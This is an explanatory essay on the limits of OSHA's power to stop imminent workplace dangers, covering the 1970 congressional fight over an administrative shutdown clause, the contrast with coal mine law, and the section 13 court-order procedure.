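# Why OSHA cannot shut down a dangerous workplace without a court order

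## What OSHA can order when it finds a deadly hazard

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 (the OSH Act) is the main United States law on workplace safety. It gives its powers to the Secretary of Labor (the Secretary), who heads the Labor Department and exercises them through one of its agencies, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA writes safety rules, inspects workplaces and proposes fines for employers who break the rules, but it cannot order anyone to stop work. An inspector who finds people digging in a trench that is about to cave in can warn them, press the employer to pull them out, and recommend that the department go to court, because only a federal judge can order the digging to stop.

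### Who the Act covers and what employers owe

The Act covers almost every private employer with at least one employee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 (OSH Act)* (2024), a legal overview written for Congress. The Act does not cover the self-employed, state and local governments, or workers such as miners whose safety another federal agency regulates. Federal agencies must run their own safety programs, consistent with OSHA's rules. A state may also take over from OSHA by running its own program with OSHA's approval (a state plan), and a few state plans give inspectors powers that OSHA lacks.

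Congress also limits this coverage through riders, which are conditions attached to OSHA's annual budget. One rider bars OSHA from spending money to enforce the Act on farms that have ten or fewer employees and no temporary labor camp. Another shields businesses of the same size in industries with low injury rates, but expressly lets OSHA act against imminent dangers there. The farm rider, as the Congressional Research Service quotes it, has no such exception. In November 2026 the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, pointed to nearly 500 OSHA inspections that these riders may have barred, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026).

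The Act requires employers to comply with OSHA's standards, which are specific rules about particular hazards, machines, substances or practices. Section 5 of the Act also contains the general duty clause, which requires employers to keep the workplace "free from recognized hazards" that are killing or seriously injuring workers or are likely to. The clause covers hazards that no standard addresses. For example, a federal appeals court upheld a general duty violation against SeaWorld after a whale attack. To win such a case, the Secretary of Labor must prove that a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognized it, that it had caused or was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that the employer had a feasible way to remove it or materially reduce it.

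Congress split enforcement among several bodies. The Secretary, through OSHA, makes the rules, investigates and brings charges. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (the Review Commission) rules on charges that employers dispute. It is independent of the Labor Department and has three members, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent. Federal appeals courts review its decisions. Federal district courts, which are trial courts, hold the power to stop dangerous work.

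### From inspection to final order

Enforcement starts with an inspector at the site, and inspectors are scarce. The number of federal inspectors fell from 846 in February 2024 to 736 in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026). The inspector general's report behind those numbers, excerpted in *OSHA faces significant challenges*, compared them with 11.6 million worksites and included OSHA's 2026 forecast of about 1,720 inspectors for 144 million workers, or one for every 84,000. The forecast includes inspectors who work for the states, as an OSHA spokeswoman explained in Business Insurance's *OSHA inspector ranks fell sharply before projected 2026 increase, agency says*, so it does not represent a hiring surge.

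The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, puts the ratio much lower, at 5.0 inspectors per million workers, enough to visit each workplace once every 191 years. Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz Practitioner Fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report* gives both figures. That ratio is one inspector per 200,000 workers, roughly the result of dividing the whole workforce among the 736 federal inspectors, so it probably leaves out state inspectors. On either count, most employers will go many years without seeing an inspector. OSHA's *current enforcement summary* shows 30,273 inspections in its latest year, down from 34,625 the year before. Of the latest year's inspections, 6,664 began with a complaint.

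An OSHA inspector may enter a workplace at reasonable times, look around, and question people. If the owner refuses entry, OSHA needs a warrant from a judge, because the Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) that the Constitution forbids OSHA to search a workplace without a warrant or consent.

If the inspector finds a violation, OSHA issues a citation, which is a written charge. Section 9 of the Act requires the citation to describe the violation "with particularity", name the rule the employer broke, and set a reasonable time for abatement, the Act's word for correcting the hazard. OSHA must issue the citation within six months of the violation, and the employer must post it at or near the place where the violation occurred.

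OSHA usually proposes a penalty with the citation. In 2024 the maximum was $16,131 for a serious violation and $161,323 for a willful or repeated one. An employer who missed the correction deadline faced up to $16,131 more for each day of delay. That daily penalty is the main incentive to meet the deadline. Criminal charges are also possible after a willful violation of a standard kills a worker.

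The employer then has fifteen working days, about three weeks, to contest the citation. If nobody contests it, the citation becomes a final order that no court can review. If the employer does contest it, an administrative law judge from the Review Commission holds a hearing, where the Secretary must prove the violation. For an ordinary standard, that means showing that the standard applied, that the employer did not comply, that employees had access to the hazard, and that the employer knew of it or could have known with reasonable diligence. The judge affirms, changes or throws out the citation. The decision becomes final after thirty days unless the Commission takes up the case, and the losing side can appeal to a federal appeals court.

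This is a fairly ordinary way to settle a dispute about a fine, but the hazard can remain in the meantime. Under section 10, which OSHA publishes as *Procedure for Enforcement*, the time allowed for correction "shall not begin to run" until the Commission enters a final order, provided the employer contested in good faith.

Suppose OSHA cites a factory for running a metal press without a guard and allows thirty days to fit one. The owner honestly believes that the standard does not apply to this kind of press and contests the citation on the tenth day. The thirty days then do not start until the case ends, and no daily penalty can build up before that. The owner may still fit the guard while the case is pending, but the citation does not require it.

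An employer who contests "solely for delay or avoidance of penalties" does not get the postponement. The Secretary can then send a second notice, charging the employer with failure to correct the hazard. The employer has fifteen working days to contest that notice too, before the same Commission.

A citation is the wrong tool for a hazard that may kill someone the same day, because it does not force an immediate correction. *Occupational Safety & Health* (1990), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, lists contesting a citation among the ways an employer can delay correcting a hazard. Even an employer who accepts the citation gets a reasonable time to comply.

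### What counts as an imminent danger

For such cases the Act has a separate provision, section 13, titled *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers*. Under its definition, a danger is imminent if it is reasonably likely to kill or seriously injure someone right away, or sooner than the Act's ordinary enforcement procedures could remove it.

The trench clearly meets the first part of the test because its unsupported walls are cracking and could collapse at any minute on the people at the bottom.

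A crane with a fraying lifting cable illustrates the second part of the definition. An engineer thinks the cable will hold today and probably this week, but will snap under normal loads within a month or two, over a spot where people work. Nobody could say that death is likely immediately. But if the employer contests a citation, the duty to replace the cable may not begin until after it has snapped. The second part exists to cover hazards like this one. Oddly, it also means that the slower the ordinary enforcement process is, the more hazards fall within the definition.

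OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, the agency's instructions to its inspectors, turns the definition into a two-part test. The hazard must threaten death or serious harm, and a serious accident must be reasonably likely either immediately or before the hazard would otherwise be corrected. The test also covers illness, so a toxic exposure can qualify if it is bad enough to shorten life or substantially reduce a person's physical or mental capacity, even if the damage shows only later. Inspectors need not decide on the day of the visit. The danger may become clear only when someone reviews the file, and OSHA can declare an imminent danger even after the employer has contested the citation.

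An imminent danger is easy to confuse with a "serious" violation, which also involves a hazard that could kill. National Law Review's *OSH Law Primer Part XV* (2025) explains that an imminent danger must be so urgent that the usual process of citation and correction would be too slow to protect the workers. In December, a missing guardrail on a platform that workers will next use in the spring may well be a serious violation, but it is hard to call it an imminent danger.

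### Emergency standards and court orders

The emergency temporary standard is the one emergency power in the Act that the Secretary can use without a judge. Under section 6, which OSHA publishes as *Occupational Safety and Health Standards*, the Secretary must issue one after finding that employees face "grave danger" from toxic or harmful substances or from new hazards, and that the standard is necessary to protect them. It takes effect as soon as the government publishes it, without the months or years of public comment that a normal standard requires. It also serves as the draft of a permanent standard, which the Secretary is supposed to finish within six months.

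An emergency temporary standard applies to a whole class of employers, such as everyone who uses a certain chemical, rather than to a single worksite. OSHA enforces it like any other standard, by issuing citations that employers can contest. It can therefore create a new duty quickly, but it doesn't give anyone the power to stop a particular job immediately.

OSHA has used its power to issue emergency standards rarely and with mixed success. The Congressional Research Service counts eleven since the agency's creation, including two for COVID-19. Courts blocked or struck down four in full and a fifth in part. In the best-known of these cases, the Supreme Court in 2022 halted a rule requiring vaccination or testing at companies with 100 or more employees. The Court thought OSHA had likely gone beyond workplace safety into regulating public health in general.

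OSHA needs a court order under section 13 to stop a particular job. On the Secretary's petition, a federal district court may require whatever steps are necessary to remove the danger and may forbid anyone to be in the dangerous place. The court must exempt people needed to fix the problem, shut the operation down safely, or keep a continuous process, such as a furnace, ready to restart.

The order can take two forms. A temporary restraining order is a short emergency order that a judge can grant before hearing from the employer. Under section 13, one granted without notice to the employer lasts five days at most. A preliminary injunction comes after the employer has had notice and lasts until the ordinary enforcement proceeding, with its citation, contest and hearing, is decided. The injunction can therefore keep people away from the fraying cable during the months when the employer does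 not yet have to comply with the citation.

### What the inspector can do at the site

Until a judge signs such an order, OSHA relies on persuasion. Its manual calls for an inspection on the day a report of imminent danger arrives, or the next day at the latest. If nobody can go immediately, the local office contacts the employer and tries to get it to remove the workers voluntarily. The office may announce the inspection in advance if that will get the hazard removed sooner.

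An inspector who finds an imminent danger tells the employer and asks them to warn the affected workers and move them away from it. To satisfy OSHA, the employer must move the workers immediately, remove or correct the hazard, and give a credible assurance that nobody will return before the place is safe. An employer who does all this without unreasonable delay will face a citation but no court action. Many employers presumably comply when an inspector tells them in person that someone may be about to die.

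If the employer will not or cannot fix the problem, the inspector asks a superior for permission to post a Notice of an Alleged Imminent Danger. Section 13 also requires the inspector to tell workers and the employer about the danger, and that the inspector is recommending that the Secretary seek a court order. The inspector also tells workers that they may refuse to work in the danger area, though this right has strict conditions, and that the Act forbids the employer to punish them for using their rights.

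The notice is a non-binding warning. OSHA tells its inspectors that the agency can neither close a worksite nor make employees leave one. If the employer reads the notice and sends the crew back into the trench, the inspector has no further power at the site.

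## Why Congress refused the Labor Department a shutdown power in 1970

Congress nearly gave inspectors the power to do more than issue a warning notice. In November 1970 the House considered a committee bill that would have let the Labor Department close a dangerous operation for up to five days without a judge. The Senate had just passed a bill with a more limited version of the same power. The OSH Act that President Richard Nixon signed on December 29 included neither clause.

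### From the Johnson bill to the lame-duck session

The argument over how much power to give the Secretary of Labor had begun almost three years earlier, in January 1968, when President Lyndon Johnson asked Congress for a national safety law, according to *The Job Safety Law of 1970*, a history by the Labor Department's historian, Judson MacLaury. Johnson's bill would have had the Secretary write and enforce safety rules for 50 million workers, with fines and jail for violators and a blacklist for those who held government contracts. Unions supported it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a national business lobby, led a campaign against it, objecting to the Secretary's broad powers and to federal intrusion on the states.

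The department then damaged its own case with "On the Job Slaughter", a booklet of gory accident photographs. Industry discovered that many of the pictures were 20 to 30 years old. The bill never came to a vote. Johnson had decided not to run again, and the Vietnam War and violence in the cities took up most of Congress's attention.

Nixon sent Congress a different plan in August 1969. A new five-person board would set and enforce the standards, and the Labor Department would only inspect. According to MacLaury, the Chamber of Commerce switched sides and supported this plan mainly because it put a board in charge instead of the Labor Department. Business had also come to accept that some safety law was inevitable. The unions opposed the plan because they wanted the Labor Department in charge.

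Democrats went back to the Johnson model. Harrison Williams of New Jersey introduced their Senate bill, and the version that reached the House floor was named for Dominick Daniels, also of New Jersey, who chaired the labor subcommittee. William Steiger, a Wisconsin Republican, and Robert Sikes, a Florida Democrat, offered a substitute under which a board would write the standards, the Secretary would inspect, and a separate commission would judge disputes. Steiger had already offered nearly the same text in committee with William Hathaway, a Maine Democrat, but it lost 19 to 15.

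Republicans could not keep the Democratic bills in committee, but they delayed them until after the November 1970 elections. That left the decision to a lame-duck session, when the old Congress still meets after voters have elected a new one. During the campaign, the Chamber of Commerce organized local opposition to the Democratic bill, which lost the bill some support in the House.

In the Senate, which acted first, a Republican attempt to replace the Williams bill with Nixon's plan failed by two votes. Jacob Javits, a New York Republican, then offered a compromise under which the Secretary would set the standards and an independent commission, the forerunner of today's Review Commission, would hear employers' challenges. The Senate accepted the compromise and passed the bill with a shutdown clause still in it.

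### What the two clauses would have allowed

The terms of both clauses appear in the footnotes of *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), a later U.S. Supreme Court case about workers who refused a dangerous job. The Daniels bill let the Secretary of Labor order a shutdown of up to five days. It also kept the separate option of seeking a court injunction.

The Williams bill, as it came out of committee, limited shutdown orders to 72 hours and required a regional director of the Labor Department to concur. On the floor, senators tightened the clause by requiring that a Senate-confirmed official authorize the inspector to act and that the department give the employer its reasons before the shutdown.

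The Steiger bill let only a federal district court order a shutdown, under essentially the procedure now in section 13.

At the cracking trench, the Daniels bill would have let the inspector order the crew out on the spot. The Williams bill, as the committee wrote it, would have required the inspector to reach the regional director first. Under the version the Senate passed, the inspector would probably have had to call Washington, since few Labor Department officials hold posts that need Senate approval, and the employer would have had to hear the reasons before the digging stopped. The Steiger bill would have required government lawyers to get an order from a judge.

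Under either House bill, an employer could lose up to five days' work before anyone had to hear the employer's side, a similarity that got little attention. The Steiger bill let a judge issue a restraining order of up to five days without notifying the employer. The bills differed over whether an official or a judge could impose that loss.

### The case against an order without a judge

Opponents objected above all to letting one official cripple a business before a court had looked at the facts. In the House debate of November 23, recorded in the Congressional Record (1970), John Anderson, an Illinois Republican, called the committee's clause an "arbitrary power". Edwin Eshleman, a Pennsylvania Republican, complained that the bill had no effective check on the inspector and no objective standard for the order. H. Allen Smith, a California Republican, wanted a court to establish the facts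 first, so that the government could not damage a plant by closing it without a hearing.

Smith's argument was hard to reconcile with another that his own side was making. Steiger told the House that the court route would be quick because federal judges were available at any hour of the day or night. John Erlenborn, another Illinois Republican, said that a no-notice injunction would probably take no more than a few hours. But a judge who signs an order without notice has heard only from the government, so the court route could not easily be that fast and still give the employer a prior hearing.

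Erlenborn's better argument was that an employer could challenge a court's order more quickly than an inspector's. The employer would know where to go, and could return to the same court that day or the next to ask for relief. To challenge an inspector's order, the employer would first have to find a court and establish that it had jurisdiction, while the five days passed. Starting with a judge therefore has an advantage even if the judge's first decision is hasty.

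Eshleman's complaint about standards was weaker. Steiger himself said that both bills provided for closing operations in cases of imminent danger, so a judge would have had to apply much the same vague words as an inspector. The judge would have been independent of the department but would have known less about workplace hazards such as trenches.

Opponents also feared that a shutdown power would compromise the government's neutrality between labor and management. The U.S. Supreme Court found this concern in a speech by Senator John Tower of Texas, in the remarks of Representative Robert Michel of Illinois, and in the minority report of the House committee. Some of these members worried especially about pressure on inspectors during a strike. For example, a union in a bitter pay dispute might report that a furnace is about to explode. The inspector would then face pressure from both sides,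 because closing the plant would halt the employer's production when a stoppage would hurt it most, and leaving it open would lead the union to accuse the government of siding with management.

A judge is better placed to withstand that kind of pressure. But requiring a court order doesn't remove the problem entirely, because the department must still decide whether to ask for one, and both sides can pressure it over that decision.

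These objections rested on an older complaint about the Secretary of Labor, whom the Daniels bill made responsible for writing the rules, inspecting, prosecuting and imposing penalties. Anderson described the Secretary as traditionally the voice of labor within the administration. Members who already saw the bill as making the Secretary prosecutor, judge and jury were most alarmed by the power to close a plant.

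### What supporters said in its defense

The supporters' best evidence came from the states. Daniels told the House that 36 states and the District of Columbia already had laws allowing administrative shutdowns. If inspectors were prone to abuse this power, there should have been many examples, but Daniels said the fear of abuse was undocumented.

Daniels's count of 36 states is uncertain, because on the same afternoon Carl Perkins of Kentucky, the Democrat who chaired the full committee, gave 36 as the number of states with general duty laws. Both statements could be true, or one man may have borrowed the other's figure. Daniels also did not say how often the states used the power, and a rarely used power will produce few complaints of abuse. Even so, the opponents were predicting harm, and a few bad cases from the states would have helped their argument a great deal.

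Hathaway argued that the clause hardly mattered, because an employer could refuse to obey an inspector's order and the inspector would then have to go to court anyway. Perkins agreed that the inspector had no power to enforce the order. Steiger replied that an employer who refused might face a penalty under the committee bill. Hathaway did not think so, and they left the point unsettled.

If Hathaway was right, the Daniels clause was much weaker than its critics feared. He still wanted to keep it because he thought most manufacturers would close the dangerous part of a factory when an inspector told them to, which would keep many cases out of court. On this reading, the order would have worked mainly as an official instruction, one step beyond the non-binding notice that inspectors post today.

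John Dent, a Pennsylvania Democrat, answered by pointing to the coal mine safety bill. When the House was considering it a year earlier, people had told him that it would close every mine in the country, and it had not. Dent admitted that some inspectors would make foolish decisions. He said many of the complaints he received were really about poor inspectors under other federal laws, whose mistakes businesses had no way to correct. He wanted to leave the Secretary in full control, able to cancel a bad order quickly. Dent said that nobody wanted a plant shut merely on an inspector's word, "but there ought to be some provision for shutting it down".

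The shutdown clause had prominent supporters outside Congress. During the Senate debate Edmund Muskie (1970), a Maine Democrat, placed in the record a letter from Willard Wirtz, Johnson's former Secretary of Labor; Stewart Udall, a former Secretary of the Interior; and a group of scientists and environmentalists. The letter listed the shutdown power among the merits of the two Democratic bills but did not argue for it separately. Muskie's own speech was mostly about who should write the standards and did not mention shutdowns. Many of the bill's supporters probably had the same priorities.

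### Daniels withdraws the clause

By the time the House debate opened on November 23, Daniels, the sponsor of the shutdown clause, had given it up. Perkins announced five amendments that Daniels would offer to the committee bill. One removed the shutdown power and relied entirely on the courts, in terms Daniels described as identical to Steiger's. Another removed a clause that would have let some workers stay away from toxic substances without losing wages, which opponents called "strike with pay".

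Daniels said he was offering the amendments "because I want a bill passed", and he did not claim that the critics had persuaded him. According to the written explanation of the amendment, business groups had "great fears about the potential for abuse", which were widespread even though there was "no documentation" for them. On the floor Daniels blamed misstatements spread around the country, and described how emotional businessmen became about the clause whenever he met them.

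William Randall, a Missouri Democrat, reported that the most frequent objection in the mail about the bill was to the power to close a business without a hearing or a court order. He had been telling constituents that they were mistaken, because an employer could refuse to close and force the inspector to go to court. He still welcomed the amendment, if only because it would reassure them.

Republicans were unimpressed. William Scherle of Iowa, the senior Republican on Daniels's subcommittee, asked where these amendments had been for the past seven or eight months, and accused the Democrats of panicking because they knew the substitute would pass. Steiger said he was pleased to see the Daniels bill moving closer to his own.

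After giving up the clause, Daniels argued that workers would be safe without it. He said that courts had shown they could respond quickly in emergencies, and that they could issue restraining orders without hearing from the employer. If the Secretary acted efficiently, he said, getting an order should take "minutes rather than hours".

The explanation gave no example of a court moving as fast as it predicted. Even Erlenborn, who was defending the court route, said it would likely take up to a few hours. The prediction also seems to count only the time after the Secretary turns to the court, leaving out the time the inspector needs to report the danger and the lawyers need to prepare the papers. Daniels did attach the condition that the Secretary use the authority "efficiently and expeditiously", and he separately told the House that he intended the Secretary to go to court "with utmost speed".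 However, neither the amendment nor the final Act sets a deadline for going to court.

### The House vote and the conference bargain

The concession did not save the Daniels bill, and Daniels's amendments never came to a vote. On November 24 the House adopted the Steiger-Sikes substitute by 220 votes to 173, according to *91st Congress > House > Vote 383* in Voteview's database of congressional votes.

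By the time of the vote, the sponsors of both House bills were proposing to leave imminent dangers to the courts, so members who cared only about that question had little reason to prefer one bill to the other. The 220 votes for the substitute therefore don't show what the House thought of shutdown orders. Members still disagreed about the standards board and the Secretary's combined powers. Thomas Pelly, a Washington Republican, announced his support for the substitute in the Congressional Record (1970) on the day of the vote without mentioning shutdowns. He called it "a vastly superior measure both in terms of equity and job safety", the same words Anderson had used the day before.

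The House and Senate had now passed different bills, so a conference committee with members from both chambers had to produce a single text. The unions had lost badly in the House, but they had the advantage in conference because, as MacLaury explains, the Democratic committee chairmen chose conferees who shared their liberal views. In December the conferees adopted the Senate bill almost unchanged. The Senate side gave way on only one significant point, the shutdown clause.

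Each side therefore got some of what it wanted. The Secretary of Labor would still write the standards, as the unions had wanted since 1968, and workers gained the right to request an inspection. Business got an independent commission to hear its challenges, which had been in the Senate bill since the Javits compromise, and the clause that had prompted so many letters to Randall was removed.

The administration's position mattered too. James Hodgson, the Secretary of Labor, had endorsed the Steiger bill in a letter that Steiger put into the House record, even though the bill withheld the shutdown power from him. Hodgson described the endorsement as a compromise meant to get a law that year. When he announced in December that Nixon would accept the conferees' text, House Republicans who had planned to fight it gave up. The House approved it on December 17 by 310 votes to 58, according to Voteview's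 *91st Congress > House > Vote 419*.

MacLaury does not say why the conferees gave up this clause, but it was probably the easiest one to concede. The House Democrats had already abandoned it in public, and their spokesman had said that the courts could do the same job in minutes. The unions would have lost far more if the conferees had given up the Secretary's power to write standards.

### Why coal mines were different

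The same Congress had made the opposite choice a year earlier. Under the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969, an inspector who found an imminent danger had to order the miners out of the affected area. The order did not need a judge's approval, and the miners stayed out until the operator removed the danger. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act* (1969), the conferees' report on that law, shows that both chambers' bills included withdrawal orders from the start. A mine operator could ask the Secretary of the Interior to review an order, but the request did not suspend it. The Senate's version also denied operators temporary relief from an imminent danger order during the review.

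Some of the same people were involved in both the coal and the workplace safety legislation. Perkins presented the coal report to the House in December 1969, and eleven months later he announced that the Labor Department would have to go to court to shut down a dangerous workplace.

Steiger gave a reason for treating general industry differently, though in the argument over the standards board. Supporters of the Daniels bill had pointed out that the coal, railroad and longshore safety laws each gave all the work to a single department. Steiger answered that each of those laws covered one limited field, while the new law would cover every conceivable kind of business and so needed a different structure. The same reasoning naturally extends to shutdown orders, but this is an inference.

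Several other explanations are plausible. The most obvious is that mining was far more dangerous. *Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977*, a 1977 Senate Committee on Human Resources report on a later mining bill, gives work-related death rates for 1973 of about one in 1,500 for mine workers and one in 12,400 for all workers OSHA covered, a roughly eightfold difference.

Mine disasters also killed many people at once and made national news, and for decades Congress had responded by expanding inspectors' powers. The 1910 law that created the federal Bureau of Mines expressly denied its staff any right to inspect mines. Inspectors gained a right of entry in 1941, and Congress passed a further law in 1952, after an explosion in Illinois killed 119 miners. In 1966 it let inspectors close dangerous areas in metal and other non-coal mines. The 1969 law followed an explosion that killed 78 miners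 in West Virginia. Deaths in factories and on building sites mostly came one or two at a time, and no comparable event in 1970 put pressure on Congress to pass a shutdown clause.

It was also reasonable to trust a coal inspector's snap judgment more than an OSHA inspector's, because coal inspectors knew mines better than OSHA inspectors could know most workplaces. The coal law required at least four inspections a year at every underground mine, and visits as often as every five working days at the most hazardous ones. Coal inspectors dealt with a single industry, while the new safety law would send inspectors into bakeries, shipyards and chemical plants, often for the first time. Dent told the House that there were then fewer than 100 federal safety inspectors in the country.

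These reasons don't fully explain why Congress treated coal differently. Construction workers died at about three times the average rate in 1973, and Congress could have allowed shutdown orders for construction alone, or for a short list of hazards such as unsupported trenches. The worry about strikes should have applied at least as much to coal, which was heavily unionized and had a long history of bitter strikes. But a broad law had many more opponents. The 1970 bill worried employers in every congressional district, while coal operators were a single industry facing a public that had recently watched miners die.

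### How much was principle

In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court said that the members who blocked the clauses objected on principle to giving federal officials unilateral authority to impair a business "without any judicial safeguards". This fairly describes Anderson, Steiger and Erlenborn, who also opposed concentrating power in the Secretary in other ways. It is less accurate for some of the others the Court listed as voicing the concern, including Randall, who thought the fear rested on a misunderstanding, and Daniels, who said nobody had documented it.

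The House and Senate also agreed more on principle than the final result suggests. The Senate was willing to let the Labor Department close a workplace, but only for a short time, with a senior official's approval and stated reasons. Few people in either chamber seem to have been comfortable with letting an inspector close a factory alone. The two chambers disagreed over whether the second person to approve the order had to be a judge.

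Congress seems to have refused the power because its supporters gave it up to get a bill passed. The Senate had voted to let a senior official order a shutdown without a judge. Daniels gave up his own clause while saying that the case against it was unproven, and the conferees gave up the Senate's clause in return for nearly everything else in the Senate bill. Congress as a whole cannot have thought a judge was always necessary, since it had just let coal inspectors act without one. The opponents' objection was sincere, but it prevailed because the supporters wanted a law that year and thought they could do without this part of it. They thought so largely because they believed a judge could act almost as fast as an inspector.

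## How OSHA obtains a court order to stop a danger

The members of Congress who gave up the shutdown clause in 1970 expected judges to act within minutes or hours, but Section 13 does not require that speed. It specifies what the inspector must tell people at the site and what a judge may order, and leaves the steps in between to the Labor Department. Under OSHA's manual, an inspector, an area director, a regional administrator and a government lawyer may all have a say before a judge hears of the danger.

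### From the report to the posted notice

Most imminent danger inspections start with a worker's complaint, according to National Law Review, though inspectors also find such dangers on ordinary visits. Before sending an inspector, the local OSHA office considers who is complaining, what the hazard is and what evidence supports the report. The inspector invites a manager and a workers' representative to join the inspection, but can start without them if the hazard is too urgent to wait. The inspector does no other inspection work until the imminent danger is over.

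An employer can lengthen this stage by refusing entry, which forces OSHA to get a warrant. The Supreme Court made these warrants fairly easy to obtain in *Marshall v. Barlow's*, which Open Casebook's *OSHA Enforcement* reprints. OSHA does not need the kind of evidence police need for a criminal search, and the Court saw no obvious reason why the agency could not get a warrant without alerting the owner. An inspector needs no warrant to look at what any passer-by can see, such as a trench in a street, but this does not help with a machine inside a factory.

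In the *Barlow's* case, the owner turned an inspector away on September 11, 1975, and a court did not order him to admit the inspector until December 30. That was a routine inspection with no known danger, so a judge would presumably act much faster if lives were at stake.

An inspector who confirms the danger asks the employer to fix it voluntarily. Under the manual, the employer can clear the area and start a permanent repair immediately, or make a good-faith commitment to repair the hazard as soon as possible and keep everyone out until then. If protective equipment would eliminate the danger, the employer can instead issue it, strictly enforce its use and continue work. On a roof, for example, harnesses and anchor points might make the job safe within an hour. The inspector must check on site that the employer's assurances are true.

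If the employer refuses, the statute and the manual differ slightly on when the inspector gives notice. Section 13(c) requires the inspector to warn workers and the employer "as soon as" the inspector concludes that the danger exists. The manual has the inspector get the area director's permission before posting the written notice. An inspector can satisfy both by warning everyone aloud immediately and posting the notice after getting permission.

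If senior officials decide not to go to court, they tell the inspector to remove the notice. Workers who had just read that their lives were in danger would then see the warning taken down, even though the hazard might not have changed.

### From the area office to the courthouse

Once the employer refuses, the area director calls the regional administrator, who oversees OSHA's offices across several states. They decide whether to consult the regional solicitor, who heads the Labor Department's legal office for the region. If the officials and lawyers agree that the case warrants it, they arrange "expedited" court action.

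The manual sets no time limit for these steps. Its only firm deadline in these cases is for starting the inspection. An inspector with clear evidence that harm will occur before OSHA can get a restraining order must confer with the area director "to determine a course of action", but the manual does not suggest one. Little is left to try except more persuasion and perhaps a call to a local fire or building department, which may have its own power to clear the site.

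The inspector's recommendation can affect whether workers can sue to make the Secretary act. In a ruling published by Docket Alarm (2021), a federal court held that it could not hear such a suit when no inspector had recommended going to court.

The Solicitor of Labor, the Labor Department's chief lawyer, can represent the Secretary in civil cases under the Act, according to the part of the federal code that appears alongside section 13 on GovInfo, the government's publishing site. The regional office therefore doesn't have to wait for the Justice Department to assign a lawyer.

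The government's lawyers file a petition in federal district court. Section 13 adopts the procedure in Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the general rule on injunctions in federal courts. If the lawyers want an order before the employer can respond, they must submit an affidavit or sworn complaint with facts that clearly show immediate and irreparable harm will occur before then. They must also certify in writing any efforts to give notice and explain why the court should not require it.

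In practice, someone who has seen the hazard, usually the inspector, has to describe it in a sworn statement, with measurements, photographs and an account of what the employer said. The inspector may still be at the site trying to persuade the employer to address the hazard.

Giving the employer notice makes the process fairer but slower. For example, in *Perez v Lear Corporation* (2015), the Secretary of Labor asked the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Alabama for a restraining order in a case about alleged retaliation rather than an imminent danger. The companies opposed the order and asked the court to strike parts of the government's affidavits. The Secretary then had to answer both filings.

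### What the judge can order

Under section 13, a judge can bar people from entering and can order the employer to make repairs, such as bracing a wall that is about to fall. The ban can cover "any individual", which on its face includes managers, subcontractors and visitors as well as employees.

Under the exceptions for essential workers, a crew could install supports in the trench even while the judge barred the pipe layers. Workers could also stay to tend a glass furnace, which runs day and night for years and can be ruined if it goes cold and the glass hardens inside. Operators could stay to shut down a chemical plant, because abandoning a reaction halfway could cause the explosion the judge is trying to prevent.

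Whether these exceptions apply depends on engineering details that few judges will know, and the people who know a plant best usually work for the employer. A judge therefore has good reason to hear from the employer before shutting down a refinery, but much less reason before stopping work in a trench, where the main thing to know is that the workers should get out.

Unlike OSHA's posted notice, a court order is binding, and an employer who ignores it is in contempt of court. The judge can fine the employer for each day of disobedience or jail a responsible manager until the company complies. But the department must first discover the disobedience, return to the judge and prove it, so an employer determined to finish a one-day job might still do so.

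### The five-day limit

Section 13 limits orders issued without notice to five days, while the general limit in Rule 65 is 14. The general limit was ten days when Congress wrote the OSH Act, and the federal courts raised it in 2009, but section 13 stayed the same. Under Rule 65, a judge can also extend an order by up to 14 days for good cause, or for longer if the other side agrees. Section 13 appears to rule out extensions, since it provides that no such order shall be effective for longer than five days.

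A court order issued without notice to the employer can last no more than five days, because the employer has had no chance to answer. If the employer gets notice before the judge rules, the limit does not apply, though the judge will still want to hold a proper hearing soon. After an order without notice, the Labor Department has five days to prepare for that hearing or persuade the employer to agree to a longer order.

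In the meantime, Rule 65 lets the employer ask the judge to cancel the order on two days' notice, or less if the judge allows. But the rule excuses the federal government from posting a bond, a deposit that private parties normally make to cover the other side's losses if the order proves wrong. An employer whose site was closed for five days by mistake would have no bond to collect from. A small business might recover its legal fees under the Equal Access to Justice Act if the government's position was not substantially justified, but those fees could be much less than the cost of five idle days.

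### What the Secretary has to prove

The Secretary must at least show that the danger meets section 13's definition. Section 13 does not mention the violation of a safety standard, but in practice the department will nearly always need a violation of a standard or of the general duty clause. This is because the order lasts only until the outcome of an enforcement proceeding, and there is no such proceeding if OSHA has nothing to cite.

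It is less clear whether meeting the definition is enough. Federal judges normally decide whether to grant a preliminary injunction using the four-part test the Supreme Court set out in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The party asking for the order must show that it is likely to win the case and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that the order is in the public interest. Some courts used to apply an easier test when a federal agency sued under a statute that specifically authorized injunctions.

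The Supreme Court rejected one of those easier tests in *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024). The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles union disputes, wanted a court to make Starbucks rehire workers it had fired during a union drive. The lower courts asked whether the Board had reasonable cause to believe that Starbucks had broken the law, and whether an injunction would be "just and proper". The Supreme Court held that judges must instead use the ordinary four-part test unless Congress clearly says otherwise.

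*Starbucks* concerned a different statute, and courts do not seem to have applied it to section 13 yet, but its reasoning probably carries over. Section 13 gives courts "jurisdiction" to restrain imminent dangers and refers them to Rule 65 for the procedure, and neither provision clearly replaces the usual test. The Secretary could reply that Congress was much more specific in section 13. The labor statute in *Starbucks* told courts only to grant the relief they thought "just and proper", while section 13 defines the danger that justifies an order. On this view, a judge who has found that danger has already found most of what Congress cared about.

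The choice of test would hardly matter for the cracking trench, because death is irreparable and the sewer pipe can wait a day. It matters more for the crane described earlier, whose fraying cable should hold this week. The government's engineer expects the cable to snap within two months, while the employer's engineer expects it to last a year. Under the four-part test, the judge has to decide which engineer is probably right, while under an easier test the judge might need to decide only that the government's fear was reasonable.

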